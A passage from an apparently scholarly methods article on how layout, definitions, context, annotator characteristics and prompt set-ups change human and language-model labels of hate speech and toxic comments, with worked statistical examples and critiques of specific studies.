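- **Tweet by tweet, hate speech first.** Workers answered the hate speech question, then saw the same tweet again with the offensive language question.
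- **Tweet by tweet, offensive language first.** The same two screens appeared in reverse order.
- **Two passes, hate speech first.** Workers judged all their tweets for hate speech, then went through the whole set again for offensive language.
- **Two passes, offensive language first.** The passes came in reverse order.

Each worker labelled up to 50 of 3,000 tweets from Davidson's dataset. Three workers labelled each tweet in each layout, which produced 44,900 annotations after the team discarded the corrupted work of two people. The researchers wanted varying levels of disagreement, so they included many contentious tweets, and Davidson's annotators had split two to one on 64% of the sample.

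| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Not every gap in this table is reliable. In the tweet-by-tweet layouts, hate speech labels were 1.4 points more common when the hate speech question came first. The article reports a t value of 5.93 for this difference, which is hard to reconcile with the percentages. With about 9,000 annotations per layout, a 1.4-point gap would give a t of only about 2 even if every annotation came from a different person. Each person supplied about 49, so the variance needs the same correction as in the news experiment.

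In the earlier experiment, Eckman and colleagues found that annotators explained 3% of the variability in labels. The same share here would multiply the variance by 1 + (49 − 1) × 0.03 = 2.4 and reduce t to about 1.3, so gaps under about 2 points could easily be chance. Chance would not easily explain the larger gaps, including the low rate of offensive labels on the single screen and the high rate of hate speech labels in the two-pass layouts.

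The majority labels also differed between layouts. Alpha between the majority labels of two layouts ranged from .629 to .740 for offensive language and from .477 to .596 for hate speech. If majorities labeled tweets as offensive or hateful about as often as individual annotators did, between 13% and 22% of tweets changed their majority label between two layouts, depending on the concept and the pair of layouts.

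Many of those tweets would probably have changed labels anyway, because different groups of three people often vote differently. If individuals agreed only as well as in Ross and colleagues' study, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the averages of two groups of three would agree at about .40 to .55 under identical instructions, so chance alone could make the hate speech figures as low as they are. Running the same layout twice would have allowed a direct comparison, but this wasn't done. But chance doesn't explain why the single screen's offensive labels agreed less with those of every other layout (.629 to .655) than the other four layouts' labels did with one another (.695 to .740).

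### Effort, contrast or fatigue

On the single screen, selecting a second label took an extra click, while in the other layouts yes and no took the same effort. Workers on the single screen gave 78 labels per 100 annotations, compared with 87 to 91 in the other layouts. The gap could be entirely due to some workers stopping after one click when both labels applied. The hate speech button came first in the list, so these workers should mostly have left out the offensive label. The results fit this explanation, since offensive labels were about 7 points less common than in the tweet-by-tweet layouts and hate speech labels only 1 to 3 points less common. Kern and colleagues regret not testing it directly with a version that reversed the buttons.

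Another possible explanation is contrast, with workers exaggerating the difference between the two concepts, as the Michigan annotators may also have done. The instructions may have encouraged this by defining offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements for hate speech, although they then gave an example of a tweet containing both. Workers who took the definition literally could never select both labels, and they were more likely to notice the conflict when they saw both buttons together.

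The hate speech rates support this explanation. They rise as the two questions move further apart, from 26.8% when both are on one screen to 28.2% and 29.6% on successive screens and 31.8% and 33.5% in separate passes. Saving clicks wouldn't explain the difference between successive screens and separate passes.

Offensive labels don't follow the same progression. Their rate fell to 54.4% when workers judged offensive language in the second pass. Fatigue is a plausible cause, since those workers had already been through all their tweets once. Eckman, Kern and colleagues, in *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, summarise the results as "some evidence of fatigue or motivated misreporting". A follow-up study in Beck's dissertation found that annotators became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on.

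Fatigue can't fully explain the results either, because workers who judged hate speech in the second pass still used that label more often than workers in either tweet-by-tweet layout. Contrast seems to best explain the hate speech rates, while saving effort or fatigue fits the offensive language rates better. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment wasn't designed to separate these three explanations.

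### What the layouts did to classifiers

The researchers trained BERT classifiers on each layout's labels for 2,250 tweets, tested them on the other 750, and averaged the results over ten training runs. One measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. On test labels from all five layouts combined, balanced accuracy for offensive language ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%, and the classifier trained on single-screen labels scored lowest. For hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

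They also report ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen tweet with the label a higher score than one without it. This measure ignores the cut-off between yes and no, so it measures how well a classifier orders the tweets. ROC-AUC ranged from .846 to .866 for offensive language and from .794 to .806 for hate speech. The classifiers learned to order the tweets about equally well from any layout, as one would expect if the layouts mainly caused a threshold shift.

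Classifiers gained no advantage from being trained and tested on labels from the same layout. If the layout had changed what the classifiers learned to label as offensive, each should have done best on test labels from its own layout. Balagopalan and colleagues did find such an advantage when they compared fact questions with violation questions, so the form of the question may change what a classifier learns in a way that the layout does not.

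Classifiers' scores depended more on the layout used to collect the test labels than on the layout used to collect the training labels. Classifiers for offensive language tended to score lower on single-screen labels, whereas classifiers for hate speech scored highest on them. A developer who tests two classifiers on labels from different layouts could therefore wrongly conclude that the one with the easier test is better.

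The classifiers' predictions agreed more closely than the majority labels had, with an alpha of .751 to .839 for hate speech. This is further evidence that much of the disagreement between majority labels was chance, because a classifier trained on thousands of labels averages out many individual quirks. For offensive language, the four classifiers trained on separate questions agreed at .861 to .901, but the one trained on single-screen labels agreed with them at only .679 to .754. Its training labels evidently differed in some systematic way, perhaps only in how many tweets had the label. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. (*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tests seven language models on the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs.)

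### Telling annotators who wrote the tweet

Information beside a comment can change its label too. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless. A classifier trained on Davidson's labels wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white speakers.

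The researchers tested whether annotators would judge such tweets differently if they were told the likely dialect or the author's likely race. They selected 1,351 tweets from Davidson's dataset and one other, and collected five labels per tweet in each of three conditions on Mechanical Turk. In the control condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw an automatic classifier's estimate of its dialect, and 81 saw the tweet with its author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Workers answered two questions with yes, maybe or no. The table shows the percentage of yes answers for tweets in African American English.

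| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the control condition were significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were personally offended. When workers saw the tweet author's likely race, they found a third fewer of the tweets personally offensive. The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Without added information, asking about "anyone" instead of "you" raised the share of yes answers by 15.6 percentage points.

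But besides information about the tweet, workers in the dialect and race conditions received instructions explaining that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. The instructions named two expressions that are considered harmless in African American English. In the race condition, the worked examples included tweets with both expressions, attributed to Black authors and marked as not toxic. Workers therefore had a rule for the words that make many of these tweets look offensive. They may have followed this rule, or guessed what the requesters wanted, without the author's race influencing their own reaction. Sap and colleagues also mention that people may try not to appear prejudiced.

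The experiment therefore supports giving annotators this whole package if a team wants them to mark fewer harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, but it can't show what the dialect or race label would do alone. The published percentages cover only tweets in African American English, so they don't show whether workers also became more lenient towards other tweets.

### Showing the post above the comment

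Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, tested how context affects toxicity judgments of 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. Each comment replied directly to a post, so the context was the post's title and image, not earlier comments. One group of Mechanical Turk workers judged the comments with the post, and a different group judged them without it. Both groups used the same definition of toxicity, and each gave 10,500 labels.

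The share of toxic labels rose from 33.5% when workers were not shown the post to 37.9% when they were. The share of comments that a majority labeled toxic rose from 28.1% to 31.1%. Workers were also more likely to see sarcasm when shown the post (34.4% compared with 26.8%). The article calls the difference in majority labels significant but gives p > 0.05, presumably a misprint.

Workers who saw the post with the comment gave more toxic labels than workers who saw only the comment (37.9% against 33.5%), but the two groups weren't judging quite the same thing. The first group judged whether the sample as a whole was toxic, and then whether the comment, the post or both made it so. They blamed only the post in 15.7% of their toxic judgments and marked the comment itself as toxic in 81.2%. This means they marked the comment as toxic in 30.8% of all their judgments (0.379 × 0.812), which is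 lower than the 33.5% for workers who saw only the comment. The post seems to have added toxic labels largely because workers found the post itself toxic, and it may even have made the comments look slightly less toxic.

This calculation is only a rough check because workers answered the question about the comment after calling the whole sample toxic. The conditions also differed in other ways, since judging a comment with its post paid $0.06 instead of $0.03 and involved more questions.

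The effect of context differed by workers' political orientation. For a subset of 500 comments, the researchers recruited separate groups by political orientation, with three workers per comment. When workers could see the post, the share of comments that a majority labeled toxic rose from 27.4% to 34.8% among left-leaning workers but fell from 10.2% to 4.8% among right-leaning ones. The fall amounts to 27 comments, and different right-leaning workers labeled the comments with and without context, so a few unusually strict or lenient workers could have contributed to it.

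Workers also agreed less when they were given a title and an image as context. Kappa fell from .36 to .20 in the subset used to compare men and women, and it fell in the other two subsets as well. The added context evidently gave workers more to disagree about, even though some had said that they couldn't recognise sarcasm without seeing more of the conversation.

### Comparing two definitions when the layouts differ

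Suppose one team labels hate speech on a single screen, while another uses a different definition and labels it in a separate first pass. If they report 27% and 33% hate speech for the same tweets, the difference is not evidence that the definitions had an effect, because Kern and colleagues found a gap of about that size with identical definitions. The six-point gap is also close to the 7.7-point difference Ross and colleagues found between people with and without Twitter's definition.

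Subtracting the known effect of a layout is unreliable because an adjustment for one concept would be wrong for another, even in the same experiment. Moving from the single screen to two passes with hate speech first raised hate speech labels by 6.7 points but offensive labels by only 2.8. There is also no reason to expect such an adjustment to fit a new definition, a different population or less contentious comments. The five layouts are more useful for estimating how much variance the choice of layout adds.

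When comparing datasets, the ranking of comments is a somewhat better guide than the number given each label. Classifiers ranked the tweets about equally well whichever layout their training labels came from, so layout is less likely to be the main reason if two datasets rank the same comments very differently. It could still be the main reason, because the offensive labels from the single-screen layout differed so much from the others.

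Comparisons between groups of annotators have the same weakness if the groups used different layouts. *Who and What?* (2026), which analyses how annotators' characteristics and a comment's language affect labels, lists the annotation set-up and item order among the influences it leaves out.

To measure a definition's effect, a team should keep the layout, tweet order and added information the same for all annotators. To test whether that effect depends on the layout, it can randomly assign annotators to every combination of two definitions and two layouts. In an invented example, annotators given a narrow definition label 25% of tweets as hate speech on a single screen and 32% in two passes, while those given a broad definition label 31% and 38%. The broad definition adds 6 percentage points in either layout. Someone who compared only the narrow definition in two passes (32%) with the broad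 one on a single screen (31%) would wrongly conclude that the definition hardly mattered.

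## Measuring how much of the variation comes from the definition

When two groups of annotators label the same comments, their labels will usually differ even if both groups use the same definition. Definition-driven variation is the part of the difference caused by giving the groups different definitions or instructions, with the comments and the population of annotators held constant. To measure it, a team has to keep all other conditions the same and estimate how much the labels would have differed under a single definition.

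### Setting up the experiment

A sound test of a definition takes six steps:

1. Choose one set of comments for all conditions before collecting any labels.
2. Recruit annotators for all conditions at the same time and, after any screening, assign them at random.
3. Change one element of the instrument and keep the rest, including the examples and the layout.
4. Collect labels from several people for each comment in each condition.
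5. Run one of the conditions twice, with separate groups, to see how much labels differ by chance.
6. Write down the analysis in advance, including the main outcome, the treatment of "unsure" answers and the rules for excluding annotators.

Teams often skip the fifth step because it costs as much as testing another definition. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends repeating annotation tasks at different times and in different settings. A high correlation between the comments' average labels in two repetitions suggests that the results are stable.

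The measured effect of a definition depends on which comments are labeled. In a pilot for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 200 people rate 800 comments, 80 from each tenth of Perspective's scale. Agreement was 90% for the lowest scores but only about 65% for scores between 0.5 and 0.6. A definition can change more labels among such borderline comments, so a team that oversamples them will detect an effect more easily but will overstate it for ordinary comments. Suppose a new definition adds 10 percentage points among borderline comments and 1 point among the rest. If borderline comments make up 5% of a platform's traffic, the effect across all traffic is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1, or about 1.5 points.

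In another pilot, Kumar and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 200 comments to find out how many they needed. The average rating was within 10% of the final average for 37% of comments after two ratings and for 78% after five. They settled on five, which is a little optimistic because the final average included the first five ratings and because testing individual comments takes many more.

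The sixth step protects against false positives from running many tests. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) corrects for this. Its three main effects of annotators' attitudes on sexism labels had p values between .006 and .013 before the correction and .039 after it.

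### One definition per annotator or several

If each annotator sees only one of two definitions, the two sets of labels come from different people. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, and researchers can estimate the size of that difference. Annotators also can't exaggerate the contrast between the definitions, because they never see both.

Kumar and colleagues used this design with Mechanical Turk workers. They asked separate groups what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic", and kept 225 answers. About 60% of the "toxic" group mentioned insults, compared with 55% of the "hateful" group and 43% of the "offensive" group. Roughly a tenth of the "toxic" group mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments, but hardly anyone in the other groups did. Each worker saw only one of the words, so these differences can't come from workers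 trying to distinguish between the words. But with fewer than 80 people per word, some of the differences could be due to chance, and people may not label comments by the criteria they describe.

If each annotator labels comments under several definitions, stable differences between annotators, such as strictness, cancel out when the definitions are compared. The experiment therefore needs fewer annotators. But the effect of the definition is then mixed with the effects of order, practice, fatigue and memory of earlier answers.

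Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 workers judge whether each of 15 tweets was hate speech, then assign each of 15 other tweets to one of five kinds of hate speech against women, or to none. According to their published counts, the share of hate labels rose from 36% in the first task to 59% in the second. Among tweets the researchers considered not hateful, it rose from 28% to 50%.

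The more detailed categories may have made workers notice more hate speech, but they always came second, and hate labels made up a larger share of the answer options in that task. A worker clicking at random would choose a hate label half the time in the first task and five times out of six in the second. The researchers mainly wanted to compare workers, and a fixed order is less of a problem for that, but their data can't isolate the effect of the detailed instructions.

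Reversing the order for half the annotators would balance out practice and fatigue, but it wouldn't stop people from carrying one definition over into the next task. One worker interviewed for the same study said that earlier tasks had "conditioned" them to expect true hate speech to contain a call to violence. If a definition can carry over between different requesters' tasks, it can also carry over between tasks ten minutes apart. Giving each annotator only one definition is therefore the safer way to compare definitions when a team can afford enough annotators.

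### Comparing the rates

The simplest result is the difference in prevalence between conditions. Its margin of error has to reflect the fact that labels from the same annotator are related:

variance of a rate = p × (1 − p) / n × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here p is the share of labels that are "harmful", n is the total number of labels, m is the number of labels from each annotator, and ρ is the share of the variation in labels that comes from stable differences between annotators. The last bracket is the same correction that the news and layout experiments needed.

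Suppose 180 annotators in each of two conditions label 50 comments each, and about 30% of the labels are "harmful". If ρ, the correlation between labels from the same annotator, is 0.03, the 95% margin of error for the difference in that percentage between conditions is about 2.1 percentage points. If ρ is 0.10, the margin is 3.3 points, but collecting the same number of labels from 900 annotators per condition, ten each, would reduce it to 1.8. Adding annotators therefore reduces the margin more than collecting the same number of extra labels from existing annotators.

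The formula also gives the number of annotators needed. If each annotator labels 50 comments, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference requires roughly 70 annotators per condition when ρ is 0.03 and 160 when it is 0.10. If comments are assigned at random, an easy and correct way to analyze the results is to calculate each annotator's rate and compare the rates between conditions.

### Finding the comments that changed

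Annotators can flag the same share of comments under two definitions but flag different comments, so a team may want to test each comment separately. This takes far more labels than most datasets have. With three labels per condition, the most extreme result is three yes answers under one definition and none under the other. Fisher's exact test, the usual test for such small counts, gives this result a p value of .10. Kern and colleagues' experiment had three labels per tweet and layout, so it couldn't have shown a significant difference for any single tweet.

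Five labels per condition are barely enough, because a split of five to none under one definition has to become one to four or none to five under the other for the difference to be statistically significant. A team should also use a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the comments it flags, to avoid the problem with chance results in Balagopalan and colleagues' comment data.

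It is better to predict which kinds of comment a change in definition should affect, then compare how often each kind is labeled toxic under each definition. If one definition excludes attacks on political parties, comments like "Greens are vermin" should be labeled toxic less often under it, while the rate for racist insults should stay about the same. A few hundred comments of each kind can show this even when no single comment has enough labels to show it alone.

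### Agreement within and between conditions

Agreement between two conditions will be low if annotators disagree within each of them, whether or not the definition matters. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, therefore propose comparing the two kinds of agreement. Their cross-kappa uses only pairs of labels in which one comes from each condition:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

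Observed disagreement is the share of such pairs that differ when both labels are for the same comment. Expected disagreement is the share that differ when the two comments are picked independently. The result then has to be compared with the agreement inside each condition:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement within A × agreement within B)

Suppose agreement is .25 among people given definition A and .30 among people given definition B. A cross-kappa of .26 then has a normalised value of .26 / √(.25 × .30) = .95, so people with different definitions agree almost as well as people with the same one, even though agreement is low overall. If the cross-kappa were .15, the normalised value would be .55, a strong sign that the two definitions lead people to flag different comments.

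The normalised value approximates the correlation between the comments' average labels after removing noise, so it mainly reflects changes in how the comments rank. A modest shift in the threshold barely affects it. If the averages were perfectly correlated, the value would be about .98 if prevalence rose from 30% to 40%, and .83 if it rose from 30% to 60%. Teams should report the difference in prevalence alongside it.

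Wong and colleagues tested the method on four million judgments of facial expressions from Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. They varied the annotators and kept the guidelines the same, but they note that the method also works for changed guidelines. The method would be useful for the layout experiment, because Kern and colleagues compared majority labels between layouts, not the agreement within each layout. They have published the individual labels, so anyone could calculate that agreement.

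### A mixed model

A mixed model estimates the definition's effect while allowing for strict annotators and for comments that nearly everyone finds harmful. For annotator i and comment j, it can be written as:

log-odds of "harmful" = β₀ + β₁Dᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ

- The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of a "harmful" label divided by the probability of the opposite label.
- β₀ is the starting level, for a typical annotator and comment under definition A.
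- Dᵢ is 0 if annotator i has definition A and 1 if they have definition B, so β₁ is the effect of switching from A to B. This is a fixed effect, a single number for these two definitions.
- uᵢ is how much more readily annotator i uses the label than the typical annotator does. This is a random effect. The model treats the annotators as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies.
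- vⱼ is the random effect of comment j, or how readily people label it harmful whichever definition they have.

If β₁ is 0.4, switching from definition A to definition B multiplies the odds of a "harmful" label by e^0.4, or about 1.49. For a given annotator, a comment with a 30% chance of the label under definition A would have a 39% chance under definition B, while a plainly harmless comment would go from 5% to about 7%. The same effect therefore moves borderline comments by many more percentage points than plainly harmless ones.

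This version assumes that the definition shifts every comment equally on the log-odds scale, which is a pure threshold shift. A team can test this by adding a term wⱼDᵢ, which lets the definition's effect vary by comment. If the estimated variation in w is close to zero, the data are consistent with a threshold shift, but if it is large, the new definition has changed the order of the comments. The corresponding term for annotators can be estimated only if each annotator uses both definitions, because it measures how each person's labels change between them.

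Leaving out the random effects can produce false findings. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), an analysis of labelled tweets, annotators' gender no longer had a significant effect once the model included random effects for individual annotators and tweets. Similarly, a definition could seem to affect the labels if a few strict annotators happened to receive it.

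### A worked example with five rates

Kern and colleagues' five layouts produced hate speech rates of 26.8%, 29.6%, 28.2%, 33.5% and 31.8% for the same 3,000 tweets. All annotators had the same definitions, so this example measures the effect of layout, but the same calculation would work for five definitions. The calculation uses the design effect, which is the total variance of an estimate divided by the variance expected from sampling alone.

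1. The mean of the five rates is 30.0%.
2. The rates differ from this mean by −3.2, −0.4, −1.8, 3.5 and 1.8 points. The squared differences add up to 29.1. Dividing by four gives a variance of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 2.7 points.
3. The sampling error for a random sample of 3,000 tweets is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 3,000), or 0.84 points. Its square is 0.70.
4. The total variance is 0.70 + 7.3 = 8.0, so the design effect is 8.0 / 0.70, or about 11.

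A researcher who considers only sampling error would report a hate speech rate of 30% with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Including the choice of layout widens that margin to 5.5 points, about the same as for a random sample of 260 tweets if layout didn't matter.

Collecting more tweets would hardly reduce the margin, because only the sampling error would shrink. With 30,000 tweets, the margin would be 5.3 points. The design effect would rise to about 105, because the layouts would have the same influence but would be compared with a much smaller sampling error. Design effects from datasets of different sizes therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

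*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* reports design effects of 13 to 15 for hate speech and offensive language in the same data. The published rates give about 14 for offensive language, which is within that range, and 11 for hate speech, which is slightly below it.

The design effect of 11 is an upper bound on what these layouts contributed, because each layout had its own group of 179 to 189 annotators, and some of the variation between the rates comes from who was in each group. If stable differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels, as Eckman and colleagues found in the earlier layout experiment, they would add about 0.35 to the variance of each rate. Subtracting that would reduce the standard deviation from 2.7 to 2.6 points and the design effect from 11.4 to 10.9. Even if annotators explained 20%, the design effect would still be about 8, so the different groups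 can't plausibly account for most of it.

The small number of layouts is a bigger source of uncertainty. If the layouts were a random sample of possible layouts, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 1.6 to 7.8 points. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* points out that comparing only two versions can show that results depend on the design, but not how widely they vary.

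### Who the annotators are

Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of raters' identity by giving the same 25,500 comments to three pools of raters: one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool identifying as neither. Each pool rated every comment five times, for a total of 382,500 ratings. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.986 times those of the African American pool. Only the difference from the LGBTQ pool was significant. If 30% of the LGBTQ pool's ratings were toxic, the control pool's share would be less than one percentage point lower.

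Even this small difference is uncertain. The researchers included comment and rater ID numbers in their regression, but the reported degrees of freedom are too few for a separate term for each of the hundreds of raters, so the analysis can't have properly accounted for clustering. If each rater supplied 400 ratings and differences between raters explained 3% of the variation, the true variance would be about 13 times the variance used in the analysis. The difference for toxicity would then no longer be significant, but the LGBTQ pool's greater readiness to mark identity attacks still would be, since the control pool's odds of marking them were 0.905 times as high.

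Averages across comments could hide disagreements that cancel out. On a four-level scale, the average ratings of the control pool and each specialised pool differed by at least one level for about 12% of comments, and neither pool was consistently stricter. But with only five ratings per comment from each pool, chance could produce many of these differences. If 60% of people in both pools would call a comment "not toxic" and 40% would call it "toxic", the average ratings of two random groups of five would differ by at least one level more than 10% of the time. Many comments are less contentious than this, so raters' identity probably explains some of the 12%, but measuring how much would have required a second control pool.

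Of the comments with these large gaps, 71% mentioned one of the two identity groups, compared with about 50% of comments with no gap. This could be because belonging to a group changes how people read comments about it, or because comments that mention these groups are more contentious for everyone.

Kumar and colleagues found much stronger associations in their main survey of 17,280 American Mechanical Turk workers, who rated sets of 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or worse as toxic and modelled how often each participant gave such ratings, so the unit of analysis is the person. The last column of the table shows how a rate of 30% would change under each odds ratio.

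| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds ratio | From 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

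Neither gender nor being conservative rather than liberal made a significant difference. The participants answered the questions about their experience of toxic content after the rating task, so the comments they had just read could have influenced their answers.

LGBTQ raters were less than a point stricter in one study and 11 points stricter in the other. The instructions could explain part of this difference. Goyal and colleagues' raters had training and definitions, while Kumar and colleagues wanted personal views and asked participants how they themselves define toxic content. Training and definitions may reduce differences between groups, but the studies also differed in their comments, recruitment and rating scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.

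In Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, detailed categories reduced the gap between women and men but not the gap between right-leaning and left-leaning workers. In the yes-or-no task, right-leaning workers marked 41.5% of tweets as hate speech and left-leaning workers 28.9%. With detailed categories, the figures were 68.1% and 45.4%, so the gap grew from about 13 to 23 points. Women marked 11 points more than men in the yes-or-no task, but the difference was no longer significant with detailed categories.

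Group characteristics may also not explain most of the variation. *Who and What?* finds that only about half of the effects that remained significant appeared in both of its statistical models. It attributes much of the variation to individuals reacting differently to particular items. Matching two conditions on age, gender and politics is therefore no substitute for random assignment.

### Whether workers follow the definition

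Some annotators may ignore the definition, so an experiment would measure the effect of showing it rather than applying it. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other Mechanical Turk workers, who shared their screens and explained their decisions as they labelled. Most put the instructions above their own opinion, largely because requesters can refuse to pay. One said they could not be subjective for this reason. Another made notes on the instructions before starting.

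But workers didn't always follow the instructions. The worker who made notes also said that they sometimes put their own values first, even when it got them into trouble. An experienced worker assumed that requesters were paying for personal judgment. Several workers searched for particular words or phrases, and one said they might choose "not hate speech" if the world seemed too sensitive that day. The researcher interviewed only nine workers and was paying them, so the interviews can't establish how common any of this is and may well overstate how closely workers usually follow instructions.

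If 60% of annotators apply a new definition and it raises their labels by 10 points, while the others label as before, the experiment will measure an average rise of 6 points. This average is right for predicting how the new instructions would change a dataset, but it underestimates how much the definitions differ.

Excluding people who fail a comprehension question about the definition can introduce a new bias, because more people will fail if the definition is difficult, leaving an unusually careful group in that condition. It is better to analyse everyone in the condition they were assigned to and report results separately for those who understood the definition.

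### The same person weeks later

Labels also change when the definition and the annotator stay the same. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had native German speakers who were fluent in English label 96 texts, half in each language, as hateful or not. Every page repeated the same short definition. Two to eight weeks later, the participants labelled the texts again. For half of them, the language had changed. The researchers expected this to make labels less stable, but it didn't.

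The 22 people who passed all the attention checks gave the same label both times in only 74.5% of cases (kappa = .49). One of them matched their earlier answers just 20% of the time, much less than random clicking would usually produce. The researchers had shuffled the response buttons, so this person may have reversed them in one round. Without that person, the average is still only 77%. Experts who worked under closer supervision on a similar task had a kappa of .89 with their own earlier labels.

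Two different participants disagreed on 35.8% of labels, while the same participant gave different labels in the two rounds 25.5% of the time. If the two rounds were independent, inconsistency within individuals accounts for about 70% of the disagreement between people, and stable differences in how people read the texts account for the remaining 10 percentage points or so. This is a rough estimate from a small group, and some people may have changed their minds, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference of opinion is ordinary inconsistency.

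Majority labels were steadier, with 88.4% staying the same (kappa = .77), but about one in nine still changed even with 22 people voting. So if a team finds that 12% of majority labels change under a new definition, it can't attribute all of those changes to the definition.

### Comparing the sources of variation

Chew and colleagues propose one equation that combines these sources. Besides an item's difficulty and an annotator's stable tendencies and passing circumstances, they add a term for interpretation, which covers cases where people disagree about what the right label is. For example, one person might always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never, and each would stand by their answer. This differs from the case of someone who considers sarcasm offensive but keeps failing to notice it.

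One analysis estimated how much error rates varied between items and between annotators. It used 500 items in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. About two months after labelling, the annotators reviewed their own and each other's labels and explanations. The main source of variation depended on what counted as an error. When an error was a label that departed from the consensus, items varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale. When it was a label that its own annotator later rejected, annotators varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.19, compared with 0.05 for items.

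The figures for people are very uncertain because there were only four annotators, and the task isn't about toxicity. The researchers also warn that two annotators may regularly agree because they learned from the same guidelines, not because they share a point of view. Their model has no term for the guidelines, so it would include any effect they have in the variation among people or items.

Definitions can't yet be ranked fairly against the other sources of variation in labels of toxic comments. Ross and colleagues found fewer hate speech labels with Twitter's definition, but the drop could be chance. Wessel and colleagues isolated the effect of a definition's content, but they studied news. There, changing the definition shifted average ratings by less than the typical difference between two people given the same definition.

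A definition can explain less of the variation in labels than annotators do and still matter more for a dataset, because individual differences average out and a definition's effect does not. If annotators explain 3% of the variation and the average rate is 30%, their rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points, three times that of the five layouts. The average over 180 annotators has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But a definition that adds 3 points to every annotator's rate adds 3 points to the dataset's rate, however many people the team hires. Hiring more people also doesn't remove the effect of a recruitment method that mostly attracts one kind of annotator.

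For future datasets, Chew and colleagues recommend having the same annotators label the same items and collecting repeated judgments. To measure the effect of a definition this way, a team could have four groups label the same comments twice, several weeks apart. One group would use definition A both times, one would use B both times, one would switch from A to B, and one would switch from B to A. If people changed 25% of their labels without a switch and 32% with one, the change of definition would account for roughly 7 percentage points. If nearly all the extra changes went from harmless to harmful in the A-to-B group and from harmful to harmless in the B-to-A group, the likely cause would be a shift in the threshold for calling a comment harmful.

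## Language models given the same instructions

Many teams now use language models instead of crowdworkers to label comments, often with the same definitions. Models don't get tired, click carelessly or try to avoid follow-up questions, so their labels may depend less on how a team arranges the task. Running the same comments through a model under many versions of the instructions is also much cheaper than hiring new people for each version.

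### Seven models and 12 set-ups

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* extends Kern and colleagues' layout experiment to models. Seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language in 12 set-ups, which combined three choices:

- The prompt asked about both concepts together, in either order, or the researchers sent a separate query for each concept.
- The prompt contained one tweet or a batch of six.
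- The prompt asked for labels alone or for labels with a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

Every model labelled all the tweets three times in each set-up, producing about 756,000 labels per concept. The definitions were the same in all 12 set-ups, so the experiment measures how layout and model choice affect the labels, but not how definitions do.

When a model repeated the task in the same set-up, its labels hardly changed (median kappa = .91). Median agreement fell to .76 between different set-ups of the same model, and to .54 between the models and the majority of Kern and colleagues' annotators. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and set-up. Much of that range comes from the choice of model, since GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini averaged 39.8%.

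| Model | Kappa, same set-up | Kappa, different set-ups | Kappa with people | Effect of batches on hate speech (points) | Spread across set-ups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .93 | .84 | .59 | +3.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | .87 | .77 | .56 | −2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .94 | .79 | .54 | −3.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .79 | .74 | .54 | −4.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 4 | .97 | .77 | .50 | −0.8 | 3.5 |
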